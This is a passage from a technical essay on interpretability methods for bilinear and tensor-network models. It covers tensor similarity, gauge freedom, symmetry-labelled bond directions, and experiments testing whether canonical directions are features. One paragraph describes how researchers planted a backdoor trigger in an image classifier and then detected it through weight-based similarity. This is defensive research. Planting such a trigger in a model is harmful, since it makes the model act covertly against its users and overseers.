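where the subscripts $A$ and $B$ mark the two networks' weights in layer $i$. Entry $(a,b)$ of $N_i$ compares hidden coordinate $a$ of the first network with hidden coordinate $b$ of the second. The trace of the last $N_i$ is the inner product, up to a constant that cancels in the cosine. If we change the second network's hidden basis by $X$, then $N_i$ becomes $N_iX^\top$, and the factor $X^{-1}$ in the next layer's weights undoes the change.

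The recursion symmetrises each layer but not the whole tensor, so it depends on the tree, as ODT does. For the two networks that compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, the entries of $N_1$ compare $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ with $x_1x_2$, and both are zero. The similarity is therefore 0, although the networks agree on every input.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that for fully symmetrised tensors, and therefore for a single bilinear layer, the score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. For deeper stacks, a score of 1 still implies that the functions are proportional, but proportional functions can also get a low score. Restricting the deep case to networks with the same kind of tree, as they do, doesn't remove this ambiguity here, because both networks are two-layer bilinear stacks.

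### The Gaussian version

Their preferred inner product is the average $\mathbb E[f(x)\cdot g(x)]$ over standard normal inputs. For two symmetric matrices, which describe quadratic functions, it equals

$$2\langle A,B\rangle+\operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B.$$

The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have similarity 0 under the plain inner product and $\tfrac13$ under this one. For higher degrees the formula has more terms, in which pairs of indices of the same tensor are set equal and summed. For degree 4,

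$$\mathbb E[f(x)^2]=24\,\|S\|^2+72\,\|\tau S\|^2+9\,(\tau^2S)^2,$$

where $S$ is the fully symmetric tensor and $\tau$ sums over one such pair. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ the terms are $4+4+1=9$, as they should be. Both networks have the same $S$, so their similarity is 1.

The Gaussian version and plain symmetrisation give 1 in exactly the same cases and differ only in the scores they assign to functions that are not proportional, although the paper describes the Gaussian version as a stricter equivalence.

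Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much it matters that real inputs are rarely Gaussian. They trained small one-layer networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, five random seeds and 14 checkpoints per run. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always $-10$. They attribute the lower correlation to the last position almost never being the answer, which leaves many weights with little effect on the result. The fixed input is also far from the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that the formula assumes.

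### Four tests of tensor similarity

Three of the paper's four main experiments use a single bilinear layer, where symmetrising the layer symmetrises the whole tensor. In the first, a network learned to classify house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. After adding 9, the researchers continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed 9 from the training data so that the network forgot it, and then brought it back.

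Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9 from those without it, most sharply in the part of the tensor for output 9. In that part, the network that had forgotten 9 resembled the networks that had never learned it. A standard comparison of the outputs and the cosine similarity of the raw weights showed the pattern much more weakly.

They also trained a second network from a different random seed, recorded how its tensor changed when it learned 9, and compared the first network with that change. The same pattern appeared. This is good evidence that the measure works across different hidden bases, because nothing aligned the bases of the two training runs.

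The second experiment used addition modulo 113, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples first and only later generalise. The training set contained 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Pairwise comparisons of checkpoints showed three blocks, corresponding to the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after validation accuracy had jumped to its maximum, and the Fourier frequencies that the solution uses settled only near the end of training.

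In the third experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues inserted a backdoor. They put a small black diamond in the upper right corner of 10 percent of the training images and labelled those images 9. The trigger then worked 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81 percent. To measure how clearly a method separates checkpoints before the attack from those after it, they took the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them:

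| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Whole tensor | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The method in the last row requires knowing the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't know. The tensor does best among the other methods and needs no images. Its margin over raw weights is modest, but this setting favours raw weights because all the checkpoints come from one training run and their hidden units stay in the same order. The score also can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless change of similar size. A defender can use it to see that the function has changed and which outputs are most affected, but finding the trigger takes further analysis.

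The fourth experiment compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model made only of attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. The model replaces the usual softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns, so each layer is a polynomial of degree 5. It has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on roughly 4 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

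One of those other measures compared outputs on Gaussian inputs, which makes the result hard to interpret because, for a single layer, the Gaussian version of tensor similarity should agree with such a comparison. If the paper used the tree recursion for the two-layer model, as its theory section suggests, some of the additional phases may reflect changes in how the layers divide the computation rather than in the function. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

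### What the comparison leaves open about directions

A similarity measure that doesn't depend on the hidden basis can't be used to choose one. For example, for $y=x_1^4+x_2^4$, a network that computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ has similarity 1 with a network that computes $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)/\sqrt2$. The matrices $N_i$ contain more detail than the final score, but their individual entries depend on the gauge. If the cores below the bond are isometric in both networks, the singular values of $N_i$ are gauge-independent and measure how much the two hidden spaces overlap, but they don't single out an axis in either space.

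Once we have a bond direction, we can use tensor similarity to compare the function of the input it defines with another function. For example, $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/\sqrt2$ has similarity 0.71 with $x_1^2$ under the plain inner product and 0.82 under the Gaussian one. We could compare a canonical direction in the same way with a direction from another training run, or with a function we already suspect the network computes.

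## Cases in which a bond direction has a known meaning

Sometimes we know what a bond direction stands for because we know how the tensor is built. Physicists label bond directions with conserved quantities such as the number of particles. In a study of bit strings, directions stood for "even" and "odd", and in a theory of how networks learn categories, one stood for "animal or plant". For each case, we ask what supplied the label and whether it belongs to a single vector or only to a subspace.

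### Conserved quantities

Take four sites in a row, each either empty (0) or occupied by a particle (1). Suppose the tensor $T_{ijkl}$ is 1 when exactly two sites are occupied and 0 otherwise. Cut it in the middle, and list the rows in the order 00, 01, 10, 11 and the columns in the order 11, 01, 10, 00:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has three blocks, one for each number of particles in the left half, because the right half must hold the rest. The middle block gives the Schmidt value 2 with the direction $(01+10)/\sqrt2$, and the outer blocks give the value 1 with the directions 00 and 11. So every direction on this bond is labeled by the number of particles to the left of the bond.

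The Schmidt values don't determine these labels. Two of the values are equal, so a standard routine could instead return $(00+11)/\sqrt2$ and $(00-11)/\sqrt2$, which mix zero particles with two. We have to decompose each block separately to get the labelled directions reliably.

If the four entries of the middle block were different, the block could have rank two. Two directions would then have the label "one particle", so the label would identify only the plane they span. Unequal Schmidt values within the block would still determine two axes in that plane, but both would have the same particle number.

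*Tensor network decompositions in the presence of a global symmetry* (Singh, Pfeifer and Vidal, 2009) describes how to label bond indices by charge for a large class of symmetries and for networks of any shape. Each tensor in the network respects the symmetry, and each bond index is written as three labels, which give the charge (such as the particle number or the total spin), which copy of that charge is meant, and the position within that copy. A copy is a space that the symmetry maps to itself and that contains no smaller nonzero space with this property. Its dimension is 1 for particle number and $2j+1$ for spin $j$.

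Copies with more than one dimension force ties. Let $M$ be the tensor reshaped at the cut, and let the symmetry act by a unitary matrix $U$ on the left half and $V$ on the right. If the tensor is invariant, then $M=UMV^\top$. The Gram matrix $G=MM^\dagger$ (where $\dagger$ is the conjugate transpose) then satisfies $G=UGU^\dagger$, so it commutes with $U$. Now take an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$:

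$$G(Uv)=U(Gv)=\lambda\,Uv.$$

So $Uv$ is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and unless $U$ only multiplies $v$ by a number for every symmetry operation, there is a tie. A standard result, Schur's lemma, makes this exact. Within each charge, $G$ can act on the second label but not on the third, so every eigenvalue occurs at least $2j+1$ times for spin $j$. (Singh and colleagues call the space of the second label the "degeneracy space", although the ties come from the third label.)

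The smallest example is a pair of spins in the state $(\uparrow\downarrow-\downarrow\uparrow)/\sqrt2$, which is unchanged when both spins are rotated together. Both Schmidt values are $1/\sqrt2$. The two-dimensional bond space carries spin one half, and this label applies to every vector in it, so neither the Schmidt values nor the label determines a preferred basis.

The labels save a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues split each tensor into a part that the symmetry fixes and a part that holds the free parameters. For the ground state of a standard magnetic chain, in a layered network with bonds of size 21, conserving particle number cuts the number of parameters by a factor of 5, and full spin symmetry cuts it by a factor of 35. Vancraeynest-De Cuiper and colleagues explain that the action of a symmetry on the bonds also reduces the classification of certain phases of matter to a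 question about the local tensors.

### Frequencies on a cycle

The symmetry can also be a shift around a cycle. Let the left side of a cut have one index $j$ with values $0,\dots,n-1$, taken modulo $n$. Suppose shifting $j$ by one, together with some orthogonal change on the right side, leaves a real tensor unchanged. By the argument above, the Gram matrix commutes with the shift, so its entries depend only on the difference between the indices modulo $n$, $G_{jk}=g(j-k)$. Since $G$ is symmetric, $g(-m)=g(m)$.

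Apply $G$ to a wave with frequency $k$ and any phase $\varphi$, $v_j=\cos(2\pi kj/n-\varphi)$:

$$(Gv)_j=\sum_m g(m)\cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k(j-m)}n-\varphi\Bigr)=\Bigl[\sum_m g(m)\cos\frac{2\pi km}n\Bigr]v_j.$$

Expanding the cosine also produces sine terms, but those for $m$ and $-m$ cancel. The eigenvalue in brackets doesn't depend on $\varphi$, so all phases of one frequency have the same eigenvalue, and together they span a plane with a cosine and a sine as its basis. Frequency 0 and, for even $n$, frequency $n/2$ are exceptions, with only one direction each.

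For a cycle of six with $g(0)=3$, $g(\pm1)=1$ and zero otherwise, we get:

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Directions, before scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $(1,1,1,1,1,1)$ |
| 1 | 4, twice | $(2,1,-1,-2,-1,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0,-1,-1)$ |
| 2 | 2, twice | $(2,-1,-1,2,-1,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1,0,1,-1)$ |
| 3 | 1 | $(1,-1,1,-1,1,-1)$ |

The first wave with frequency 1 peaks at position 0. Shifting it by one place gives $(1,2,1,-1,-2,-1)$, which has the same eigenvalue but peaks at position 1. The bond therefore determines the frequency of one wave per cycle but not the position of the peak, which is specific to the program's output.

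The symmetry allows different frequencies to have different eigenvalues, but it doesn't require this. Take the exact table for addition modulo 6, with $T_{abc}=1$ when $c$ is the remainder of $a+b$ and 0 otherwise. The Gram matrix for $a$ is 6 times the identity, so all six directions tie and the Schmidt values don't even separate the frequencies. (The addition network in the previous section settled on particular frequencies during training, which the exact table doesn't prefer.)

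We can still recover the frequencies from the shift matrix $S$, because $S+S^\top$ has a different eigenvalue, $2\cos(2\pi k/n)$, for each frequency $k$. Recovering a phase would take something that breaks the shift symmetry. Over the complex numbers, each plane splits into two waves running in opposite directions. The shift multiplies them by different factors, which distinguishes them, but a real Gram matrix still gives them equal eigenvalues.

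### Summaries of prefixes

Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019), in *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, train matrix product states on sequences and interpret the bond directions as summaries of what came before. The tensor's entry for a sequence is the square root of its probability. A cut divides each sequence into a prefix $a$ and a suffix $b$, and the Gram matrix on the prefix side is

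$$\rho_{aa'}=\sum_b\sqrt{\pi(a,b)\,\pi(a',b)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of the prefixes. The off-diagonal entries measure how far two prefixes share the same continuations. If all training sequences are distinct and equally likely, an off-diagonal entry is just the number of shared suffixes divided by the number of sequences. Eigenvectors of this matrix therefore tend to group prefixes that behave alike.

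Their worked example is the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. With length 4 there are eight such strings. The prefixes 00 and 11 can both precede 00 or 11, whereas 01 and 10 can both precede 01 or 10. In the order 00, 11, 01, 10,

$$\rho=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors include $E=(00+11)/\sqrt2$ for even prefixes and $O=(01+10)/\sqrt2$ for odd ones. The next core combines them with one more bit:

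$$E_3=\frac{E\otimes0+O\otimes1}{\sqrt2},\qquad O_3=\frac{E\otimes1+O\otimes0}{\sqrt2}.$$

The core updates the parity. A bond of size 2 is enough for strings of any length. Because later cores use the parity this way, it is a feature and not just a convenient name.

However, $E$ and $O$ both have the eigenvalue ½. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{E+O}{\sqrt2}=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\qquad\frac{E-O}{\sqrt2}=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1).$$

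The first does not depend on the prefix, and the second is positive for even prefixes and negative for odd ones. This pair is as canonical and as easy to interpret as $E$ and $O$. The block structure is the reason to prefer $E$ and $O$, since an even prefix never shares a suffix with an odd one. The total parity is fixed, so the parity of the prefix plays the same role as the number of particles on the left. Bradley and colleagues use these blocks in their analysis and assume one eigenvector from each.

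Because the eigenvalues are tied, the Gram matrices of the two sides don't determine the whole tensor. Bradley and colleagues point out that they do when the eigenvalues are distinct, because we can then match prefix and suffix eigenvectors by eigenvalue. Here, matching $E$ with $E$ and $O$ with $O$ gives the even strings, while matching $E$ with $O$ and $O$ with $E$ gives the odd ones, and both sets of strings have the same two Gram matrices. The training algorithm avoids this problem by applying the earlier cores to the data to compute the last core.

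### What happens when strings are missing

With only a sample of the even strings, the even direction becomes $\cos\theta\,(00)+\sin\theta\,(11)$. Bradley and colleagues derive the angle from three counts. If 00 has $d_1$ suffixes in the sample, 11 has $d_2$, and they share $s$, their formula is equivalent to

$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2s}{d_1-d_2}.$$

For $d_1=5$, $d_2=3$ and $s=2$, the angle is 32 degrees instead of the ideal 45. If the two prefixes have the same number of suffixes and share at least one, the angle is exactly 45 degrees, no matter how many strings are missing.

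We can use this to estimate how much data we need for the label "even" to be accurate. In a random 20 percent sample of the strings of length 16, the prefixes 00 and 11 share about 330 suffixes and their counts typically differ by about 50, which gives an angle of about 43 degrees. In a 2 percent sample, they share about 3 suffixes and their counts typically differ by 18, so the direction lies only 10 degrees from one of the two prefixes and barely represents "even". With so little data, the two largest eigenvalues may also come from the same block, and a bond of size 2 would then lose the other parity altogether.

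Bradley and colleagues ran their algorithm with bonds of size 2 on strings of length 16, using up to 20 percent of the data and ten random samples for each fraction. They predicted the distance between the learned and true distributions from the angles, and the average results matched the prediction well. The prediction is partly a fit, because it takes the average number of shared suffixes and the growth of the differences from experiments. They hope that such directions can be "a proxy for the meaning of substrings" in a language, but the experiments cover only parity, where the right summary was already known.

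### Categories in deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, study a network without any nonlinearity, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. This is a tensor train with two cores and one bond. The input selects an item, and the network learns to predict its properties. Their toy data contain four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
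|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition of this table produces four modes, each pairing a direction over items with a direction over properties. If the starting weights are small and the learning rate is low, each mode grows almost independently of the others. A mode with singular value $s$ and initial strength $a_0$ has the strength

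$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. It therefore stays close to zero for a while and then rises quickly to $s$. For the table as printed here (the simulations multiply it by a constant) and $a_0=0.0001$, the value Saxe and colleagues use, the modes reach half their final strength at these times:

| Mode | Direction over the four items | Singular value | Half learned at |
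|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | $(1,1,1,1)/2$ | 2.65 | $1.9\,\tau$ |
| Animal–plant | $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ | 1.73 | $2.8\,\tau$ |
| Bird–fish | $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | $4.6\,\tau$ |
| Tree–flower | $(0,0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | $4.6\,\tau$ |

Broad distinctions are learned first, as studies of children's learning have also found. This order depends on having two layers. In a network with a single weight matrix that starts near zero, the same modes all reach half strength at about $0.7\,\tau$.

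The order also leads to a characteristic mistake. In this example, the prediction for "salmon can fly" rises to about 0.43 as the network learns that animals differ from plants, then falls back to 0 as it learns that birds differ from fish. So the modes account for errors during learning and also sort the finished table.

### The modes and the hidden units

These modes are properties of the product $W_2W_1$, and the basis of the hidden units between the two matrices is still as free as on any other bond. Saxe and colleagues show that small starting weights divide each mode's strength evenly between the two matrices and narrow this freedom to roughly a rotation. Training doesn't favor any particular rotation, so a single hidden unit usually responds to a mixture of modes.

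In their simulations, two networks that started from different small weights ended up with different responses in individual units but nearly the same similarities between items. With large starting weights, even the similarities differed. To find "animal–plant" in a trained network, we therefore have to decompose the whole map, as a canonical form does.

### Which categories have their own direction?

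The animal–plant direction is unique up to sign, since no other mode has the same singular value. The bird–fish and tree–flower modes have equal singular values, because exchanging the animals with the plants, along with their properties, leaves the table unchanged but swaps the two modes.

An arbitrarily weak new property can therefore regroup the items. Suppose the canary and the rose share a property such as "brightly coloured", with strength 0.1 instead of 1. The squared singular values of the last two modes become 1.01 and 1, and their directions turn by 45 degrees to approximately

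$$\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1).$$

The first now separates the canary and rose from the salmon and oak. Saxe and colleagues show the same regrouping with a full-strength property and explain that the decomposition depends on the whole dataset. Because of the tie, even a weak property can cause the complete change, while the animal–plant direction doesn't move. If we instead give the canary and the salmon each a second property that no other item has, the singular value of bird–fish rises to 1.41, and both fine distinctions then have their own directions.

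The same thing happens in larger hierarchies. Saxe and colleagues analyse a model in which properties pass down a regular tree and occasionally change on the way. With very many properties, all modes at one level of the tree have the same singular value. For eight items in a binary tree, the levels have 1, 1, 2 and 4 modes. A mode's singular value therefore shows how fine a distinction the mode makes, but below the first split it can't tell apart the different distinctions at the same level.

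Other structures in the same paper follow this pattern. Items on a ring produce the frequencies derived above. Separate clusters produce one direction each in the paper's example, where the clusters have 4, 2 and 3 items and different singular values. Clusters of equal size and tightness would have equal singular values, and mixtures of their directions would be equally valid.

Even without a tie, a direction may match its label only loosely. Saxe and colleagues hide a category of 40 items and 40 properties in random data with 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. They calculate that the network can learn the category "easily" at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, which is above their threshold for learning anything about it. But their formula for large datasets gives a cosine of only about 0.43 between the learned property direction and the true one.

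### A vector or a subspace?

| Case | What supplies the label | What the label identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Particle number | A fixed total | A vector if the number occurs once on the bond, otherwise a subspace |
| Spin $j$ | Rotation symmetry | A subspace of at least $2j+1$ dimensions |
| Real waves on a cycle | Shift symmetry | A plane for most frequencies |
| Parity of a prefix | Even and odd prefixes share no suffixes | One vector each, after separating the blocks |
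| Animal–plant | The known items and properties | A vector, from the singular values alone |
| Bird–fish and tree–flower | The known items and properties | A plane, unless the data break the tie |

In all these cases, the label of a bond direction relies on open indices that already have a meaning, such as sites, bits or items. Distinct Schmidt values can help separate the directions, but directions with equal Schmidt values can still keep their labels if a conserved quantity distinguishes them.

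How easily a direction can be named is a poor test of whether it belongs to the tensor. The original toy data contain no property related to colour, but a program may return $(1,-1,-1,1)/2$ from the tied plane, and someone looking at the items could reasonably call that direction "bright versus dull".

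## Testing whether canonical directions are features

Someone who decomposes a trained network usually has no conserved quantity or table of items with which to label the bond directions. To find out whether a canonical direction is a feature, meaning a unit that later layers use, they have to experiment on the network. Some obvious experiments can't distinguish a feature from a mixture of features.

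### Reasons to expect features

ODT computes its directions from the whole network, so they reflect what every later layer does with a coordinate. It ranks the directions by their share of the output tensor. In Dooms and colleagues' SVHN model, the top-ranked directions looked like edges and digits.

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). For each class, they computed eigenvectors as they did for "True minus False" in the digit challenge. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke in two positions. For trousers, the gap between the legs is an important edge. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent.

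The patterns also reappeared after retraining. Across five runs, the leading eigenvectors of models of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space of MNIST would have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03.

The class labels help to select the directions in these results. Pearce and colleagues also decomposed a digit model without the labels. They built a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, then took its singular value decomposition, which is close to what ODT does at the bond above the layer. The first direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. The second depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Later directions were harder to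 describe, and the result was not much easier to interpret than the decomposition by class.

In language models, Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. On inputs where such a feature was active, a single eigenvector of the bilinear layer predicted the feature's strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. In a separate comparison, training the autoencoder sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The autoencoder's features, learned from data, therefore agreed better with the eigenvectors, computed from weights, as the autoencoder converged, which is hard to explain if the eigenvectors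 are artefacts.

A further argument comes from training. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, study a bilinear layer whose interaction matrix $Q$ approaches a target $Q^\star$ by gradient descent in very small steps. They assume that small starting weights have already aligned $Q$ with the singular vectors of the target. The strength $c_i$ of each singular mode then changes at the rate

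$$\dot c_i=-k_i\,(c_i-s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target's singular value and $k_i\ge0$ depends only on how strongly that mode is present in the two weight matrices. No mode affects another, much as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. If this holds in practice, singular directions are the pieces in which the network acquires its function, and one could delete a single piece without disturbing the rest.

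In *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025) make the broader claim that when a tensor train replaces a layer's weight matrix, its bonds are "new latent spaces", which they expect to develop representations relevant to the task. Building the tensor train involves splitting the matrix's row and column indices into several smaller indices each and factoring the reshaped array. Data then pass through the cores one after another, so each bond carries intermediate values, like the hidden layer of a small linear network.

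The position paper supports this expectation by argument, not by experiments on bond features. It also acknowledges that a gauge transformation multiplies the bond features by a matrix. A canonical form would remove that freedom, but in a converted layer, renumbering the hidden neurons can also create or remove bond directions, even though it doesn't change what the network computes. For example, the four weights $(1,0,0,1)$ reshape into the identity matrix, which needs a bond of size 2. Renumbered as $(1,1,0,0)$, they reshape into a matrix of rank one, which needs a bond of only size 1.

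### Two features that overlap

Suppose a two-layer network computes

$$y=a^2+b^2,\qquad a=x_1^2,\qquad b=0.6\,x_1^2+0.8\,x_2^2.$$

The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are orthonormal under the plain inner product. In that basis $a$ is the vector $(1,0)$ and $b$ is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the two have length one and meet at 53 degrees. The second layer's matrix is

$$aa^\top+bb^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},$$

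with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, which are the Schmidt values of the bond. There is no tie, so the canonical directions are unique up to sign. They are $a+b$ and $a-b$:

$$y=\tfrac12(a+b)^2+\tfrac12(a-b)^2.$$

The uniqueness comes from requiring perpendicular directions, which $a$ and $b$ are not.

One can object that this function gives no reason to prefer $a$ and $b$, because the formula on the right is also a sum of two squares. The objection is correct for a single output, but a second output answers it. Let the network return $a^2$ and $b^2$ separately, so that each output uses exactly one of the two features. The Gram matrix now adds the contributions of both outputs,

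$$(aa^\top)(aa^\top)+(bb^\top)(bb^\top)=aa^\top+bb^\top,$$

which is the same matrix as before. The canonical directions are still $a+b$ and $a-b$, now with Schmidt values 1.26 and 0.63.

The weights do contain the features, even if every output mixes them. Take the outputs $a^2+b^2$ and $a^2+2b^2$, and call their matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$. Then

$$C_2C_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.75\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

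whose eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0.75,\,1)$, the directions of $a$ and $b$. This calculation works because it compares the outputs with each other, whereas the Gram matrix adds them up.

How wrong the canonical directions are depends on the relative strength of the features. If the second output stays $b^2$ and the first grows, the angles change as follows:

| First output | Schmidt values | First direction to $a$ | Second direction to $b$ |
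|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 1.26 and 0.63 | 27° | 63° |
| $2a^2$ | 2.10 and 0.76 | 7° | 44° |
| $10a^2$ | 10.02 and 0.80 | 0.3° | 37° |

If one feature is dominant, the first direction closely matches it. The second direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it can't match the weaker feature. If the features are equally strong, neither direction matches a feature, even when the overlap is small. For example, if $a$ and $b$ had a cosine of 0.01, the directions would still be $a+b$ and $a-b$, each about 45 degrees away from both features.

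Something similar happens in a language model that Pearce and colleagues examined. They describe a hand-picked output feature that becomes active when a negation such as "not" meets a negative sentiment. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two perpendicular features $n$ and $s$ has this form,

$$ns=\tfrac14(n+s)^2-\tfrac14(n-s)^2,$$

with equal and opposite eigenvalues and eigenvectors that mix the two. Pearce and colleagues indeed report that a sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors equally and cancels out. The two eigenvectors explain the calculation well, but "negation" and "sentiment" are names for the sparse autoencoder's features, not for the eigenvectors. In their discussion of limitations, Pearce and colleagues say that orthogonality may make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

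A bond of size $r$ also has at most $r$ perpendicular directions, so at most $r$ features can have one each. For example, a plane can contain three features at angles of 120 degrees, and three outputs can each square a different one. The squared Schmidt values are then both 1.5, and no choice of perpendicular axes matches more than one of the three features. Researchers who look for features in language models usually allow for many more features than dimensions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) decomposes activations with 1,024 dimensions into 16,384 dictionary entries.

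### Accuracy after truncation

Truncation is the usual first check on a canonical form. We remove the weakest directions, and if accuracy barely drops, the subspace spanned by the remaining ones must carry the information that the network needs. This check doesn't show whether the individual directions are features.

Let the columns of $V$ be the directions we keep. Truncating the bond replaces every hidden vector $h$ by $VV^\top h$. If we rotate the kept directions among themselves with any orthogonal matrix $O$, then

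$$(VO)(VO)^\top=VOO^\top V^\top=VV^\top.$$

The SVHN model kept its accuracy with most of its dimensions removed. Rotating the remaining directions would not change the truncated network's answer on any image, so its accuracy would be the same under any such rotation.

A curve that records accuracy after each removal contains more information, since it tests a sequence of subspaces. But truncation favors directions that preserve much of the output, and a mixture of features can preserve more than a single feature does. For $y=a^2+b^2$, keeping only the mixture $a+b$ preserves 94 percent of the tensor's squared norm, while keeping only the feature $a$ or only the feature $b$ preserves 68 percent.

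### Gaps between the Schmidt values

The useful test that takes the least compute checks whether a direction is stable under errors in the weights, and it needs no data or retraining. A direction passes if the gaps between its Schmidt value and the neighbouring values are large compared with those errors, because the perturbation bounds then guarantee its stability. If its value is tied or nearly tied with others, the direction fails, and we should interpret the subspace spanned by the tied directions as a whole.

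The overlapping example passes this test easily, with values of 1.6 and 0.4. So the test can rule out a direction that the tensor doesn't determine, but passing it doesn't show that a direction is a feature.

### Retraining the network

Next, we train the network again from different starting weights. The two networks' hidden bases are unrelated, so we compare the canonical directions as functions of the input. The recursion that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use for tensor similarity gives a matrix $N$ of inner products between one network's canonical directions and the other's. The singular values of $N$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces that the two sets of directions span.

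The subspaces agree if all these singular values are close to 1. For the individual directions to agree as well, $N$ must have one entry close to $\pm1$ in every row and column and little else. The matrix

$$N=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

passes for the subspace and fails for the directions. Both singular values are 1, but each direction in one network is an equal mixture of two directions in the other.

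Pearce and colleagues published a result of this kind for single directions, finding cosines of 0.8 to 0.9, though for eigenvectors selected by class labels. These cosines show that the leading eigenvectors aren't accidents of one training run, but not that they are features. In the example, $a+b$ has a cosine of 0.89 with each of $a$ and $b$. Every network that learned the same function in the same two layers would return $a+b$ exactly, so even perfect agreement wouldn't distinguish a feature from a mixture.

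### Removing one direction at a time

To ablate a unit direction $v$, we replace $h$ by $h-v(v^\top h)$ and see what changes. Comparing the size of this effect with that of ablating a random control direction from the same subspace is circular, because the first canonical direction is defined to have the largest effect. For one copy of the bond, the squared change in the tensor is $v^\top Gv$, where $G$ is the Gram matrix, and the first canonical direction maximises this quantity. For a random direction, the expected squared change is the average of the squared Schmidt values.

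The test should therefore compare selectivity. A canonical direction passes if the effect of removing it is more concentrated on one recognisable behaviour, such as the response to a single class or type of input, than the effect of removing random directions when both effects are similar in size.

The two-output example fails. Removing $a+b$ turns both $a^2$ and $b^2$ into $\tfrac14(a-b)^2$, so neither output survives. Removing $a$ in the same way sets the first output to zero, but it also changes the second to $(b-0.6a)^2$, because the features overlap. To remove $a$ alone, we have to subtract a vector that $b$ doesn't respond to:

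$$h\;\to\;h-a(h)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

where $a(h)$ is the value of $a$. An ablation experiment with perpendicular projections could therefore miss real features.

Pearce and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they tested whether their eigenvectors cause the network's decisions. They built masks to add to images so that the network would misclassify the images as a chosen digit. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so they took each mask from the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse, of a set of leading eigenvectors. Each mask then activates its own eigenvector and no others in the set. For the digit 3, the masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network classified more images as 3.

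This is good evidence that the eigenvectors matter to the network, but the control is a weak test of whether they matter individually or only through the space they span. Shuffling the pixels destroys the spatial pattern and moves the mask out of that space, and the model had learned to ignore such noise during training. Random mixtures of the unshuffled masks would distinguish the two cases.

### Sparsity of the cores

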